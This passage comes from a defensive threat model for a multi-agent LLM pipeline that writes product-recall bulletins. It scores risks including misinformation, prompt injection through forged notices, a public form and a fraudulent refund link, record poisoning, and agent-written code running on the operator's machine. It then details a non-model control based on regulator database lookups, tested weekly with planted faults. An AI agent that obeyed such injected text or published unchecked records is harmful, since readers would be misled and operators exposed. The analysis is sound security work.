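| Unbounded consumption | 8 (6) | 8 (6) | 8 (6) | 8 (6) | 8= (8) |
| Hidden context exposure | 9 (3) | 9 (3) | 9 (3) | 9 (2) | 10 (3) |
| Direct prompt injection | – | – | – | – | 1= (20) |

With internal data, sensitive information disclosure moves from seventh place to third. The Writer could name an injured customer even without an attacker, and at 365 bulletins a year this could easily happen once, so the likelihood rises to 3.

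Code execution raises three categories. Text that misleads the Extractor no longer has to get past four other agents before it does damage, because the script runs immediately on the operator's machine. Excessive agency and improper output handling both rise to 15, and T11, which covers attacks through code that agents write, now applies. The script could also read keys from a settings file, which raises sensitive information disclosure to 12. Supply chain drops to seventh place although its score is still 10, so the operator should read the scores as well as the ranks.

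The editor provides only limited protection. If they catch half of the 73 wrong records, about 36 a year still reach readers, and misinformation stays first with a score of 16. They are better at spotting a strange refund link, so indirect injection falls to 10. Poisoning moves up to second because the Analyst saves its records before the editor sees anything. The risk from improper output handling stays the same, since the editor's own browser may be the first to run a hidden script. Having an editor also adds T10, the overloading of human reviewers, to the threat model.

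The public form makes the largest difference. Someone who can submit fifty versions of an attack in a morning is in practice a user, so attacks through the form count as direct injection in the table. At one success a month, direct injection scores 4 × 5 = 20, the same as misinformation. The form also gives strangers a faster way to fill the store with false records and run up the model bill. If an agent answered the submissions, the risk of hidden context exposure would rise too.

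### The entry for misinformation

A ranking only helps if the operator acts on the first line. This is the full entry for misinformation in the bulletin as built.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | The bulletin gives a wrong detail about a recall, reports one that doesn't exist or omits a real one. |
| Path | The Extractor misreads a notice, invents a missing detail, copies a forged notice or returns no record. The Analyst saves the result, the Writer states it as fact, the Checker finds that draft and records agree, and the Publisher sends it. |
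| Lost safeguard | No user asked a question, so nobody compares the answer with what they expected. |
| Assumptions | The pipeline handles 20 recalls a day with a 1% error rate. Regulators' databases are correct, most recalls are in them by 05:00, and forgers can't write to them. |
| Control | Before release, ordinary software looks up every entry in a regulator's database by maker and model number and compares the remedy and date. It holds back entries that don't match. It also lists new recalls in the database that the draft lacks, and adds a short notice with a link for each. |
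| If the control fails | If the software can't reach a database, it holds that regulator's entries and alerts a named member of staff, who can also stop the Publisher. |
| Test | Once a week, in a run that publishes nothing, staff plant 20 faults: five wrong digits, five forged notices, five wrong remedies and five missing recalls. The software should catch all 20. |
| Remaining risk | The control misses errors in the official notice, badly worded hazards and recalls that no database lists yet. |
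| Review | Staff repeat the scoring when the model changes, when a regulator redesigns its database and when anyone adds a source. |

The control uses no language model. Agentic Threat Modeling warns against preventive controls that depend on a model following its instructions, and a second Checker with stricter instructions would be such a control.

Its main drawback is delay. If two of the day's 20 recalls aren't in a database by 05:00, staff have to check those two entries by hand when they get to work, which takes about ten minutes.

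Even if the software catches all 20 planted faults in the first weekly test, it could still be missing up to 14% of such faults (at the 95% confidence level). After ten perfect weeks, that figure falls to 1.5%, provided that staff plant different faults each week.

Suppose the control stops only 90% of the wrong records in real use, because some errors are in wording that no database can check. About seven a year would still reach readers. The likelihood falls from 5 to 3 and the score from 20 to 12, the same as poisoning. Indirect prompt injection then ranks first with 15, and the operator's next entry should cover the fraudulent refund link, which a lookup by maker and model number would not catch.
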